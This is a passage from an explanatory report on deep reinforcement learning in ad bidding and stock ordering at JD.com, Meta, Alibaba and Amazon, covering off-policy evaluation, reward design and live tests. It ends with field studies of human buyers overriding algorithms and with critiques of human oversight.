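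$$\hat V^{\text{DR}}_t = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\,\hat Q(s_t,a) + \rho_t\left(R_{t+1} + \gamma \hat V^{\text{DR}}_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

The value after the last decision is zero, and the final estimate is the average of $\hat V^{\text{DR}}_0$ over all the records.

For a single decision, suppose the model predicts that a high bid earns 10 and a low bid earns 5. The new policy's predicted value is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. If a recorded high bid earned 12, the estimate from that record becomes 9.5 + 1.8 × (12 − 10) = 13.1. The estimator is right on average if either the model or the recorded probabilities are correct. Over many decisions it still multiplies weights together, so with a poor model its estimates can vary almost as much as those from importance weighting.

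### Rawat's test of the estimators

Rawat tested these methods in the same discount simulation that showed the cost of short-sighted pricing. The methods had to rank six pricing policies using only 500 recorded runs of the market. The true returns, measured in the simulator, ranged from 3.95 for full price down to 3.61 for both random discounts and the short-sighted rule. Fixed discounts of 5% and 10% and a policy trained with conservative Q-learning fell in between.

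Rawat generated three kinds of log. In the first, every discount was random. In the second, the short-sighted rule set the prices, with some random variation. The third imitated a firm that had changed its pricing over the years, with each run following one of seven past policies. The table gives the average rank correlation between the estimated and true returns.

| Log | Direct method | Doubly robust | Importance weighting |
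|---|---|---|---|
| Random discounts | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| Short-sighted rule with variation | −0.33 | −0.17 | −0.65 |
| Seven past policies | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

The first result occurred because the random log contains very few examples of a market where customers expect almost no discount, even though it contains plenty of examples of every action. Customers who keep seeing random discounts come to expect moderate ones, whereas a policy that always charges full price leads them to expect almost none. Three-quarters of the situations that the full-price policy reached lay at or beyond the edge of what the log covered. As a result, the direct method undervalued full price by 0.23, and the effective sample size for that policy was 1.5 out of 500.

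A policy picked at random from the six would fall 0.20 short of the best on average. The policy picked by the direct method fell 0.21 short with the random log and 0.25 short with the short-sighted one, so the method was no better than picking at random. With the log from seven past policies, the shortfall dropped to 0.04.

That log made the task easier because four of the six tested policies were among the seven that had produced it. The policy trained with conservative Q-learning was not among them, and its effective sample size stayed at 1.5. The direct method still estimated that policy's value to within 0.01, so varied logs can also help evaluate new policies if the model is good.

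Meta's log came from one controller with slight noise, so it most resembles the short-sighted rule's log. It contains many small variations in the bid but few campaigns that reached the evening with a very different share of their budget left. A firm that keeps the logs of its retired policies can better judge the next one, though Rawat's results do not remove the need for a live test.

### Newer systems that deploy the network

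Several platforms have since put the neural network itself into production. The most recent full deployment is at the Chinese retailer JD.com. *TUGB* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes the network, which sets bids for search ads. It first learns to imitate recorded bidding, then improves through reinforcement learning in a simulator made up of eight neural networks. The more the eight networks' predictions differ, the lower the reward, which serves the same purpose as Meta's penalty on untried bids. In a live comparison, the version trained with eight simulator networks raised JD.com's main measure by 2.32%, while a version trained with one raised it by 1.32%.

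The simulator does not run during live bidding, so disagreement among its networks cannot block a bid. The method also cannot make up for information that developers leave out. When JD.com transferred the system to food delivery, the developers initially omitted delivery times, and the policy spread budgets badly over the day until they added this information.

At Taobao, Mou and colleagues trained a separate network to score spending plans and restricted the bidder to plans close to recorded ones. Without this restriction, some plans spent too much and others left large parts of the budget unused. The scoring network picked the better of two plans about 75% of the time on plans it had not seen in training. That is well above chance, but still a weak basis for launching a policy without a live test.

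Too much caution can also limit a policy's performance. In *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration*, Yao, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a bidder repeatedly on its own plans, starting from cautious, low-quality records. It improved at first, then stalled well below the best achievable result. Rewarding it for plans unlike the recorded ones got it past that plateau within three rounds. They tested this only in simulated auctions, and in a live system advertisers would lose money on the unusual plans that failed.

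Gradual launches limit that cost. *HOBA* (2026) describes a bidder that started on 5% of a platform's ads, with 1,247 campaigns and a combined budget of $2.1 million. A larger test on 4,982 campaigns followed in December 2025. *AHBid* (2026) reports a two-week live test in August 2025 of a system that plans budgets across several advertising channels.

Even a randomized live test can exaggerate the benefit, because campaigns with the new policy may bid against campaigns with the old one. If the new policy takes one sale from a campaign in the comparison group, the gap between the groups widens by two sales although the total has not changed. *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated benchmark to detect this. It tests each algorithm with all 48 advertisers using it and again with only half, and checks whether the other half lose out. Alibaba's results suggest that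 both tests are necessary.

### Whose interest the reward serves

Platforms earn more when advertisers spend more, so the platform that owns a bidding agent and the advertiser who uses it can have different interests. Yang and colleagues say explicitly that on platforms that both sell the ads and run the bidding, the algorithm should raise the platform's revenue as well as advertisers' sales. Their benchmark sets a minimum price so that advertisers cannot gain at the platform's expense by colluding on low bids. A reward shared among advertisers, like the one at Alibaba, could encourage such low bids.

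The published live tests measure success in different ways. The delivery company Meituan reports its results in *Generative Large-Scale Pre-trained Models for Automated Ad Bidding Optimization* (2025).

| Platform | Change in advertisers' sales | Change in advertisers' spending |
|---|---|---|
| Taobao | +3.0% to +3.4% | −1.8% to +1.1% |
| Meituan | +2.2% | About −8%, implied by a 10.7% higher return on spending |
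| Meta | +0.17%, on a stand-in for value | Up, by an unstated amount |
| JD.com | Not reported | +2.3% |

The Taobao and Meituan results are clearly good for advertisers on average. JD.com's are harder to interpret because its main measure of success is advertisers' spending. Yuan and colleagues argue that the policy does not simply spend more, since it also met advertisers' limits slightly more often. A second measure, "target cost", rose by 3.57%, but its confidence interval (−0.18% to +5.96%) includes zero.

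JD.com's training reward also favors spending. The advertiser sets a target for the average cost of a sale, and the reward for a campaign is

$$R = \left(1 - \left|1 - \frac{\text{actual cost per sale}}{\text{target cost per sale}}\right|\right) \times \text{number of sales}$$

With a target of $50, 100 sales at $50 each earn a reward of 100, but the same 100 sales at $40 each earn only 80, although the advertiser has saved $1,000. Whenever sales cost less than the target, the formula reduces to total spending divided by the target, and the number of sales cancels out. The policy is therefore rewarded for finding cheaper sales only if they let it spend more before the average cost per sale reaches the target. This may satisfy an advertiser who wants as many sales as possible at up to $50 each, but it would not satisfy one who treats $50 as a maximum and hopes to pay less. A formula that does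 not penalize cheap sales would remove the problem, and the same paper gives one as an example.

Meta's reward is closer to the advertiser's goal, but the discount factor introduces a smaller mismatch. At 0.9998 per minute, a sale at the end of a week-long campaign counts for 13% as much in training as one at the start. Most advertisers probably value the two equally. The controller's fixed formula may limit how far discounting shifts spending toward the start of the week.

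Bidding stops when the budget runs out, which gives advertisers strong protection, and they can also end a campaign early. Neither safeguard helps them notice a policy that spends the whole budget slightly less well than it could. Advertisers can see what they paid for each sale in their own campaign, but only the platform can run an experiment to show what another policy would have achieved with the same money.

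## Ordering stock at Alibaba and other online retailers

A retailer that orders its own stock pays for its policy's mistakes, whereas an advertising platform spends other companies' money. Ordering too little sends customers elsewhere, and ordering too much ties up cash and warehouse space. By October 2025, Alibaba was using DeepStock, a deep reinforcement learning system, to decide how much to order for more than a million combinations of product and warehouse on its Tmall store.

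A retailer usually reviews a product's stock at fixed intervals, and an order arrives after a delay, the *lead time*. Under the classic rule, a *base-stock* policy, the retailer sets a target for total stock, including goods in transit, and orders enough to reach it. If the target is 150 units and the retailer has 60 in the warehouse and 40 in transit, it orders 50.

Backtests are more trustworthy for ordering stock than for trading or bidding. Ordering more umbrellas does not change how many people want one, so developers can replay past demand and calculate what almost any ordering policy would have sold. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) rely on this argument at Amazon in *Deep Inventory Management*. The main gap in the records is demand for a product while it is out of stock.

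### A general method against specialized rules

Early results were modest. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?* (Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues, 2018; published in a journal in 2022) tested an actor-critic method called A3C on three textbook problems. In six small cases where the researchers could calculate the lowest possible cost, A3C's costs were 3.0% to 6.7% above it. A plain base-stock rule was 3.8% to 9.9% above it, but a base-stock rule that also caps each order was only 0.2% to 1.5% above.

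Finding good hyperparameters took about 3,000 training runs, each using around 24 hours of processor time. The simple rules have one to three adjustable numbers, which a computer can optimize in seconds or minutes. Some of the A3C runs produced policies that never ordered anything or let stock grow without limit.

In the third problem, where a warehouse supplied ten shops, Gijsbrechts and colleagues had the network choose base-stock targets instead of order quantities. The network did 9% and 12% better than fixed targets in two test cases. DeepStock later applied a similar idea on a much larger scale.

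### Amazon's differentiable simulator

Amazon avoided much of the tuning by calculating directly how orders affect profit. Tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus deliveries minus sales, so a computer can work out how a slightly larger order in March would have changed profits through June. Amazon's method, Direct Backprop, adds up these effects over a whole replay of past demand and adjusts the network to raise profit, with no need for a critic. Researchers call this kind of replay a *differentiable simulator*.

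Amazon estimated demand for out-of-stock products from visits to their web pages. If 5% of visitors normally buy a product and 200 people view it while it is unavailable, the simulator adds 10 units of demand.

In a 19-week backtest, the learned policy earned 79% of the profit possible with perfect foresight, compared with 65% for Amazon's existing base-stock method. A simple adjustment for delivery times raised the base-stock method to 74%, so much of the learned policy's apparent advantage came from a weak baseline. The simulator assumed that suppliers always delivered the full order.

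The live test was stronger evidence. Madeka and colleagues randomly assigned 10,000 products to the learned policy or the existing method for 26 weeks. The learned policy held about 12% less stock, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points, and revenue did not differ significantly. The published results give no range for the revenue effect, so a small loss of revenue remains possible. The test did not include the adjusted base-stock method.

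Amazon has published little about what happened next. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) reports only that the method "was successful in experiments" at the company, which does not show that Amazon adopted it for all its products.

### What DeepStock controls

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of a large deployment. The state contains 190 numbers about a product, such as its supplier, lead time, demand forecasts and upcoming promotions. It also includes the stock on hand and the deliveries due. The action is the number of units to order, typically chosen every four or seven days.

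Alibaba judges the policy by two measures. With $h_t$ units on hand at the start of day $t$ and demand for $d_t$ units, over $N$ days,

$$\text{stockout rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\mathbb{1}(d_t \ge h_t), \qquad \text{turnover time} = \frac{\sum_t \max(h_t-d_t,\,0)}{\sum_t \min(h_t,\,d_t)}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 on days when demand used up the stock and 0 on other days. Turnover time is average closing stock divided by average daily sales. A product that runs out on 10 days out of 100 has a stockout rate of 10%. If, on average, it sells 12 units a day and has 60 left at closing, its turnover time is five days.

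In the training reward for Alibaba's published offline test, lowering the stockout rate by one percentage point was worth about as much as shortening turnover time by two days. For the product above, that means accepting 24 more units in the warehouse to avoid one day out of stock in every 100. This reward does not fully reflect lost sales, because the stockout rate counts a day with one disappointed customer the same as a day with a thousand.

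Tuning was the main obstacle to using ordinary deep reinforcement learning. DDPG and PPO each have at least ten hyperparameters that may need adjusting, and the best values change with the data. One trial of DDPG on Alibaba's data took about 24 hours, so ten trials in sequence took ten days. Alibaba aims to retrain the policy every month and a half.

*AI vs. human buyers* compares ordering by staff with an earlier reinforcement learning system that needed a separate model for each group of similar products. Maintaining the system took a dedicated team of scientists, so for much of its range Alibaba kept a simpler method that forecast demand and then calculated the best order.

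### Building a stock target into the policy

Xie and colleagues changed what the network's output means. In the base-stock version, the network outputs a target $\mu(s)$ for state $s$, and the order is

$$q = \max\{\mu(s) - \text{tot}(s),\ 0\}$$

where $\text{tot}(s)$ is all the stock on hand and on its way. In the coefficient version, the network outputs five coefficients $c_j(s)$, which multiply four measures of past and forecast demand and a constant:

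$$q = \sum_{j=1}^{5} c_j(s)\,f_j$$

DeepStock combines the two, so the weighted sum becomes the stock target:

$$q = \max\left\{\sum_{j=1}^{5} c_j(s)\,f_j - \text{tot}(s),\ 0\right\}$$

The numbers below are invented to illustrate one order.

| Input | Value | Coefficient | Contribution to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales last week | 70 | 0.2 | 14 |
| Sales last month | 270 | 0.1 | 27 |
| Forecast for next week | 90 | 0.8 | 72 |
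| Forecast for next month | 330 | 0.1 | 33 |
| Constant | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| **Target stock** | | | **151** |

The policy orders 51 units when 60 are on hand and 40 are in transit, and none when the two add up to 180. For a product that sells a hundred times as much, the same coefficients give a target of 14,605. This scaling helps one network handle both slow and fast sellers.

The formulas help most early in training, when a network gives much the same output for every input. A network that outputs order quantities might then order 50 units a week of a product that sells 40, and stock would grow indefinitely. With a stock target, ordering stops once stock reaches the target. The coefficients also make orders rise with demand from the start. Because base-stock ordering keeps inventory in a narrower range, the critic trains on similar situations more often and learns their value sooner.

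None of this shrinks the set of possible policies. The current stock is one of the network's inputs, so the network can learn to cancel the subtraction. To order 500 units when 1,000 are already in stock, it only has to set a target of 1,500, and it can produce any target by changing the coefficient on the constant.

Columbia Business School calls these structures guardrails in its summary of the research, but they make bad orders less likely rather than blocking them. Xie and colleagues do not describe a fallback, a procedure for approving retrained versions, or a mechanism that blocks bad orders in live use. Managers have some control over the goals because the reward weights adjust automatically to the service and turnover targets they set in Alibaba's operating system.

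Maggiar and colleagues tried using inventory theory in a different way, by adding a penalty to the training reward. For each extra unit already in stock, the order should fall by between zero and one unit, and the penalty grows when the policy breaks this rule. They tested it on grocery sales in Ecuador, where an earthquake in 2016 caused a surge in demand. After the surge, one policy trained without the penalty held more stock than it had encountered in training. It then ordered even more, which pushed stock higher still.

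Most policies never did this. Among 200 policies trained on samples of 1,000 products, the median reward was about 2,200 with or without the penalty, but the mean without it was about −735,000 because a few policies failed catastrophically. A developer who trained one policy and got a typical result would not have seen the problem. With 10,000 products, the mean without the penalty was close to the median, so more varied data also reduced the risk of such failures. The penalty does not guarantee that a policy will avoid them, because training applies it only in situations that the policy reaches.

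### Tests on simulated and recorded demand

Xie and colleagues first tested the base-stock version on artificial demand. They compared DDPG, PPO and a differentiable simulator, trying 50 sets of hyperparameters and rerunning the best five with five seeds each. The table shows how far costs exceeded the best achievable, first without and then with the base-stock formula.

| Method | 20 sales histories, unrelated daily demand | 20 histories, demand linked from day to day | 10 histories, demand linked from day to day |
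|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 8.9% → 7.9% | 12.7% → 7.5% | 15.1% → 8.3% |
| PPO | 5.0% → 3.4% | 19.4% → 10.7% | 16.8% → 10.9% |
| Differentiable simulator | 44.6% → 26.4% | 7.1% → 6.6% | 9.5% → 9.7% |

The formula helped in eight of the nine cases and made almost no difference in the ninth. It also reduced the tuning needed. In the first setting, PPO overtook the differentiable simulator after seven configurations with the formula, compared with 32 without it. DDPG did so after 11 instead of 17.

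These tests favor the formula in one respect, because they assume that customers wait for late goods, and base-stock rules are often optimal under that assumption. On Tmall, as at Amazon, the sale is usually lost when an item is out of stock. Base-stock rules are not optimal when sales are lost and lead times vary, so Amazon had its network output order quantities directly.

Alibaba's own data gave a more realistic test. The developers trained policies on 50,000 product histories from July to September 2024, used 5,000 others to decide when to stop training, and tested the policies on 5,000 from February to April 2025. They ran ten hyperparameter trials for each method. The table compares every version with DDPG using both formulas, and positive numbers mean worse results. The last column converts the two measures into days at the exchange rate used in training.

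| Method and formula | Stockout rate (points) | Turnover time (days) | Combined (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, none | +10.10 | +6.13 | +26.3 |
| DDPG, base-stock | +6.03 | +6.46 | +18.5 |
| DDPG, coefficients | +4.41 | −0.41 | +8.4 |
| Differentiable simulator, none | +2.10 | −1.25 | +3.0 |
| Differentiable simulator, base-stock | +2.18 | −2.81 | +1.6 |
| Differentiable simulator, coefficients | +1.74 | +3.80 | +7.3 |
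| Differentiable simulator, both | +1.91 | +0.23 | +4.1 |

DDPG was by far the worst option without the formulas, and adding them improved it greatly. They mattered much less for the differentiable simulator, and adding the coefficients made it worse. DDPG's final lead over the best simulator version was 1.6 days on the combined measure. That lead is small compared with the differences between versions of the same method, and the published table gives no range across seeds. Alibaba had already stopped testing PPO at this scale because it generally did worse than DDPG.

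### Three results from live use

Alibaba then deployed DDPG with both formulas and measured the effect in three ways.

| Period | Products using DeepStock | Comparison | Turnover time | Stockout rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of imported products | The other 90%, before and after | −9.53 days | −0.83 points |
| April 2025 | All imported and 87% of domestic products | Simulation of the incumbent | −1 day (imported), −2 days (domestic) | No distinguishable change |
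| July–August 2025 | Imported products | Same months of 2024 | −20% | Not noticeably worse |

The pilot has the largest effect measured in days, but it also has a serious selection problem. Alibaba chose products that were doing badly, and some of them would probably have recovered anyway, for example after clearing stock left over from a failed promotion. Difference-in-differences cannot remove this recovery from the estimate, because it would mostly affect the pilot group.

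By April 2025, most products had already switched to DeepStock and few were left for a comparison, so Alibaba simulated what the incumbent would have done with the delivery times and review periods that actually occurred. This compares DeepStock's real results with simulated results for the incumbent. If the simulation omits something that raises or lowers stock in practice, the resulting difference looks like an effect of DeepStock. Running DeepStock through the same simulator and comparing the result with its actual stock levels would help measure that error.

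The domestic gain also depends on comparison with a weaker method. Because there were so many domestic products, the incumbent method used a cruder search for the best order than it did for imports. Turnover time fell most for the best-selling domestic products, by about four days, and by less than a day for the slowest sellers.

Alibaba estimates that the April improvement would cut 5 billion yuan of stock by 350 million, or 7%. Columbia Business School puts the reduction at about $50 million and the saving in capital costs at $1.8 million a year, before deducting the cost of building and running the system.

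The year-on-year comparison has no control group. Alibaba chose July and August because they have no major sales events, but suppliers, products and demand could all have changed since 2024. In April, DeepStock's advantage on imports was about one day. That would account for the full 20% drop in turnover time only if stock had been turning over every five days, so other changes probably explain part of it. Xie and colleagues use this result mainly as evidence that performance stayed stable through retraining. However, a retrained version could still have ordered badly for a few hundred products without noticeably changing the average over all imports.

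### JD.com's reference decisions

JD.com gives its network more guidance before reinforcement learning begins. *ORPR* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an optimization program first replays past demand and picks how many days' stock to order for each category. The program minimizes the value of the stock held while keeping lost sales below a limit. The developers adjust that limit until the result matches the company's actual turnover, so the program's decisions reflect managers' existing preferences. The network then learns to imitate those decisions.

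Reinforcement learning then refines the network trained by imitation. Half of the reward depends on staying close to the reference decision. The other half comes from a simulator and is +1 if the network's order does better on both turnover and lost sales, −1 if it does worse on both, and 0 otherwise. This stage takes five to six hours on one graphics processor. The network has fewer than a million parameters, while Alibaba's networks have up to billions.

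In a backtest on snack foods, the system cut total costs by 9.7% compared with JD.com's existing method. A simple rule, a standard base-stock formula using the same demand forecasts, cut them by 7.0%.

A second test covered a major sales promotion. Imitation alone cut costs by 10.0%, and reinforcement learning guided by the optimization program left the saving almost unchanged at 9.9%. The program had learned mostly from ordinary weeks and was too cautious before a surge. Another round of training that used experts' past decisions as the reference raised the saving to 11.2%.

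JD.com ran a live test of the algorithm in September 2025 on 331 snack products, covering 3,899 combinations of product and warehouse. Managers chose the products, favoring those for which staff rarely changed the computer's orders, and the researchers matched them with similar products still using the existing system. Favoring these products makes the algorithm's effect easier to isolate, but the test does not show how the algorithm would perform where staff intervene often.

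| Comparison | Turnover time | In-stock rate |
|---|---|---|
| With matched products | −5.27 days | +2.29 points |
| With matched products, adjusted for September 2024 | −4.07 days | +0.47 points |

The adjustment removes about four-fifths of the improvement in availability, which suggests that the chosen products were already easier to keep in stock. Zhao and colleagues call the remaining gains causal, but the test lasted only 30 days, was not randomized and has no published confidence intervals. It also compared the whole system with the existing one, so it cannot show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

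### Whether learned policies now beat good simple rules

The later work shows that large retailers can use deep reinforcement learning to order stock, which changes the practical conclusion of Gijsbrechts and colleagues more than the scientific one. The method they tested needed thousands of training runs to match good rules on small problems. Alibaba now runs one policy for its whole product range after far less tuning, and Rawat treats this deployment as a different kind of evidence from the earlier benchmarks.

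None of the live tests, however, compared a learned policy with the best simple rule. Amazon's control was a base-stock method, although the backtest had already shown that a small adjustment improved it. Alibaba and JD.com compared their policies with the methods they already used. When researchers included a good simple rule with recent forecasts, the learned policy's advantage was small. On the Ecuadorian data, Maggiar and colleagues' learned policy earned 0.6% more than a forecast combined with a base-stock rule over 85 weeks, and 0.9% more over a longer period that included the earthquake. Even a 0.6% gain could be worthwhile for a large retailer, but it is much smaller than comparisons with existing methods suggest.

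Alibaba could settle the question by randomly assigning a few thousand of its products to a capped base-stock rule that uses the same forecasts, and leaving the rest with DeepStock. Each product would need the same method in every warehouse, because shortages in one warehouse might affect sales in another. The test would cost little if the simple rule is nearly as good, and it would give Alibaba a tested fallback.

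## When human buyers can overrule the algorithm

According to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), most firms that adopt data-driven tools still let managers override them, because managers may have information that the tools lack. Alibaba's algorithms used to recommend how much stock to order, and human buyers could ignore the recommendations. Before it built DeepStock, the company tested a deep reinforcement learning system whose orders were final.

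### Alibaba's test of final orders

Jiaxi Liu, Shuyi Lin, Linwei Xin and Yidong Zhang describe the test in *AI vs. human buyers* (2023). The test began in April 2020 at a Shanghai branch of Freshippo, Alibaba's supermarket chain, and continued at Tmall from August 2020 to November 2021, according to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*.

In the first version, one learning program chose the orders using data such as page views and social media trends. A later version also modeled the supplier, whose deliveries depend on how much the retailer orders. This version used *fictitious play*, a method from game theory in which each player repeatedly chooses the best response to what the other has done so far.

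Liu and colleagues report that the algorithms reduced both stockouts and inventory compared with human buyers. For products with $10 million of sales a day, they estimate that the first version could add $19 million a year to profit (about 0.5% of sales) and the second $31 million (about 0.8%).

The algorithms did best on products that sell too rarely to justify much of a buyer's time, such as toilet brushes. By the end of the test, algorithms ordered more than half of Tmall's products, including all the slow sellers. A buyer had previously managed up to several thousand products, and that number fell by 70%. For a buyer with 3,000 products and a 40-hour week, that would raise the time available per product from 48 seconds to 160.

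Some tasks stayed with people. Xin told Chicago Booth that suppliers share inside information that a model cannot capture, and that they may find it "weird" to have no person to deal with. Products with frequent promotions and price changes also need a buyer to coordinate with departments such as marketing.

Three of the test's four researchers worked at Alibaba. Chicago Booth does not report how the company divided products between people and algorithms, but by the end the division was clearly not random. The later algorithm also had a model of the supplier's behavior, so the test does not isolate the effect of the right to override. Buyers who saw that model's estimates might have ordered equally well.

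### Why larger orders led to more empty shelves

Chinese cities locked down intermittently during the test. Buyers reacted by placing much larger orders, yet their products ran out more often than those the algorithms managed. Liu and colleagues call the larger orders panic buying and link them to the *bullwhip effect*, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from shops to suppliers.

Their explanation is that suppliers deliver large orders more slowly when every retailer wants more. In Xin's example, the model might predict that an order twice the normal size will have a 30% longer lead time and a 20% lower *fill rate*, the share of the order that the supplier delivers.

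Suppose a shop has 110 units left and sells 20 a day, so its stock will last five and a half days. A normal order of 100 units has a fill rate of 90%, so 90 units arrive after five days, half a day before the stock runs out. A double order of 200 units has a fill rate of 72%, so 144 units arrive after six and a half days, when the shop has been out of stock for a day. That may also be more than the shop needs once the alarm has passed.

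Ordering more in a shortage may be rational. In this example, the double order brings in 54 more units, which would help if the shortage lasted. Selection could also explain part of the difference. Shoppers were hoarding staples such as toilet paper, and if buyers managed more of these products than the algorithms did, they would have had larger orders and more stockouts even with good judgment. The evidence that people overreacted is plausible but weaker than evidence from a randomized comparison.

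### When an override adds value

An override helps when the buyer knows something that the policy does not, and usually hurts when the buyer is reacting to noise. Let $g$ be the average gain from a well-founded override, $c$ the average loss from an unfounded one, and $p$ the share of overrides that are well founded. Overrides add value overall only if

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{g+c}$$

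Suppose a policy places 1,000 orders. In 50 cases, the buyer has useful private information, such as news of a local festival, and changing the order gains $200. In the other 950, changing it loses $20 on average. Overrides then make money overall if the buyer has such information for more than about 9% of the orders they change.

| Buyer | Changes made in the 50 cases | Changes made in the other 950 | Share well founded | Net effect |
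|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 40 | 100 | 29% | +$6,000 |
| Reacts to noise | 40 | 500 | 7% | −$2,000 |
| Rarely questions the policy | 5 | 10 | 33% | +$800 |

The buyer who rarely questions the policy has the highest share of well-founded overrides but misses most of the possible gain of $10,000. A firm therefore has to look at missed opportunities as well as the overrides people make.

When the policy improves, a buyer whose overrides used to make money can start losing it. If new data let the policy handle most of the unusual cases, only ten might remain. The selective buyer would gain $1,600 by fixing eight of them but lose $2,000 if the 100 unfounded changes continued, for a net loss of $400. Firms should therefore measure the value of overrides again after each major upgrade.

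A retailer can compare the policy's original order with the buyer's by saving both and replaying past demand against each. For a shortage, the replay would also need a model of how suppliers respond to larger orders.

### What field studies of overrides found

The most informative field studies involve algorithms other than deep reinforcement learning, but staff face the same choice of whether to follow them. Kesavan and Kushwaha ran an experiment at a car parts retailer and found that merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Their overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining ones.

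A likely reason is that new parts, unlike mature ones, have too little sales history for an algorithm to learn from. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a study of sales forecasts at another large retailer, fits this explanation. It reports that managers improved forecasts when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but made them worse when others in the business pressured them or their incentives conflicted with accuracy.

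Workers can also depart from an algorithm because its instructions are hard to follow. At Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells packers which box to use and how to arrange the items in it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had more information than the algorithm and found a better solution. At other times they could not or would not carry out a complicated plan, often one that filled the box very tightly. Overall, the departures increased packing time.

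Discretion seems more valuable when the algorithm is basic. *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) studied a chain that gave some of its stores recommendations based on a moving average of past sales. Compared with stores that got no recommendations, these stores improved their service level by 2.9% without holding more stock, and their managers spent 36.5% less time on ordering each day.

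Managers often ordered popular items early or in larger amounts because they expected a rise in demand that the moving average did not yet reflect. They tended to postpone orders for unpopular items for fear of unsold stock. Li and colleagues conclude that discretion complements a simple algorithm. However, their comparison measures the system and the managers' discretion together, so it cannot show how much the overrides contributed.

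The managers' own explanations also don't show whether their overrides came from knowledge or bias. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), the abstract of a talk on a similar field experiment, reports that managers postponed some recommended orders and rushed others, and attributes this to behavioral biases. The same behavior can also come from knowledge, and only the results of individual overrides can show which was the cause.

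### Automation bias and Green's critique

People can also fail by deferring too much. Automation bias can lead them to miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or to follow its advice despite evidence that the advice is wrong.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews evidence that experts also show automation bias, and that it persists after training and explicit instructions to check the system. In one study, London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations do not reliably help, and in some experiments they led people to trust wrong recommendations more.

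US judges show the opposite problem. They often depart from the recommendations of risk-assessment tools, but typically by detaining defendants whom the tool would release. By contrast, staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

Green argues that part of the difficulty is inherent in overseeing an algorithm. An organization usually adopts an algorithm because it outperforms people, then asks those same people to catch its mistakes. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one, and people's skills decline when they stop practicing.

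Many of the 41 policies on government algorithms that Green reviewed treat a human decision-maker as the safeguard that makes an algorithm acceptable. Green concludes from the evidence above that if people cannot correct the algorithm's errors, this safeguard provides false reassurance, lets a flawed system stay in use, and shifts blame to frontline staff. For example, after a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, even though the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

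Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it, show evidence that any human oversight works, and submit both to public review. An algorithm that people would have to correct constantly should be improved or abandoned.

This critique concerns courts, police and welfare agencies, where mistakes can violate people's rights. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes an op-ed in which Green and a co-author extend the warning to companies. A retailer would not need public approval to order stock, but it could make the same mistake if it required a buyer to approve thousands of orders a week and then blamed the buyer for a bad one. Before counting approval as a safeguard, the retailer should test whether buyers catch errors, for example by inserting a few deliberately wrong orders and canceling any they approve.

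Green's argument applies to judgments about individual decisions, so it is not a reason to remove a stop switch or to end reviews of the policy's overall results.

### What people are still needed for

A common reply to this critique is that people can deal with rare events that an algorithm has never encountered. For example, *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions that unsupervised pricing software listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at £0.01, mistakes that anyone who looked at the prices would have seen. The £0.01 prices cost many small sellers up to £100,000.

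The lockdowns complicate this reply, since they were a rare event and the algorithms seem to have handled them better than people did. This may be because slower deliveries showed up in supplier records, so an algorithm could learn from them. But a supplier's private warning that a factory will close next month does not appear in any data feed, so a buyer who hears it has a good reason to overrule the algorithm.

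If the system allows it, that buyer can enter the later delivery date and let the policy recalculate the order instead of replacing it themselves. The new order then accounts for what only the buyer knows, while the computer still does the arithmetic. Entering the date also creates a record that colleagues can check once they know whether the factory closed.

Another reason to keep people involved is that someone has to answer for the losses. Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* argues that reviewing outputs can no longer sustain public accountability when systems keep learning and set their own intermediate goals, despite the common assumption that responsibility stays with a person who reviews outputs or can override them. Naming a responsible person is still useful if that person controls the decision that caused the harm. For a stock-ordering policy,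 this is often the manager who chose the reward or approved the latest version, rather than the buyer who saw one order for 48 seconds.

### Making overrides more selective

A firm that forbids overrides also loses the good ones. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, a newsletter item, describes managers who bypassed a staffing system because it recommended cuts after brief slowdowns in package volume. Amazon planned stricter enforcement, which would lead to more mistaken cuts if the managers were right about the slowdowns.

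*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens et al., 2024) describes a more selective approach that the online fashion retailer Zalando tested. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, using a demand forecast and a program that maximizes profit within limits. Category managers can then deepen a product's discount, but they must apply the same discount in every country. In the period studied, their overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

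The researchers ranked these overrides by a simple prediction of the difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries, all from the half with the worst predictions. Zalando secretly blocked the managers' discounts for a random part of this group. The second experiment lasted 13 days in eight countries, covered the whole range of about 650,000 products and blocked both good and bad overrides. The table shows how blocking affected the products that managers had tried to discount.

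| Overrides blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
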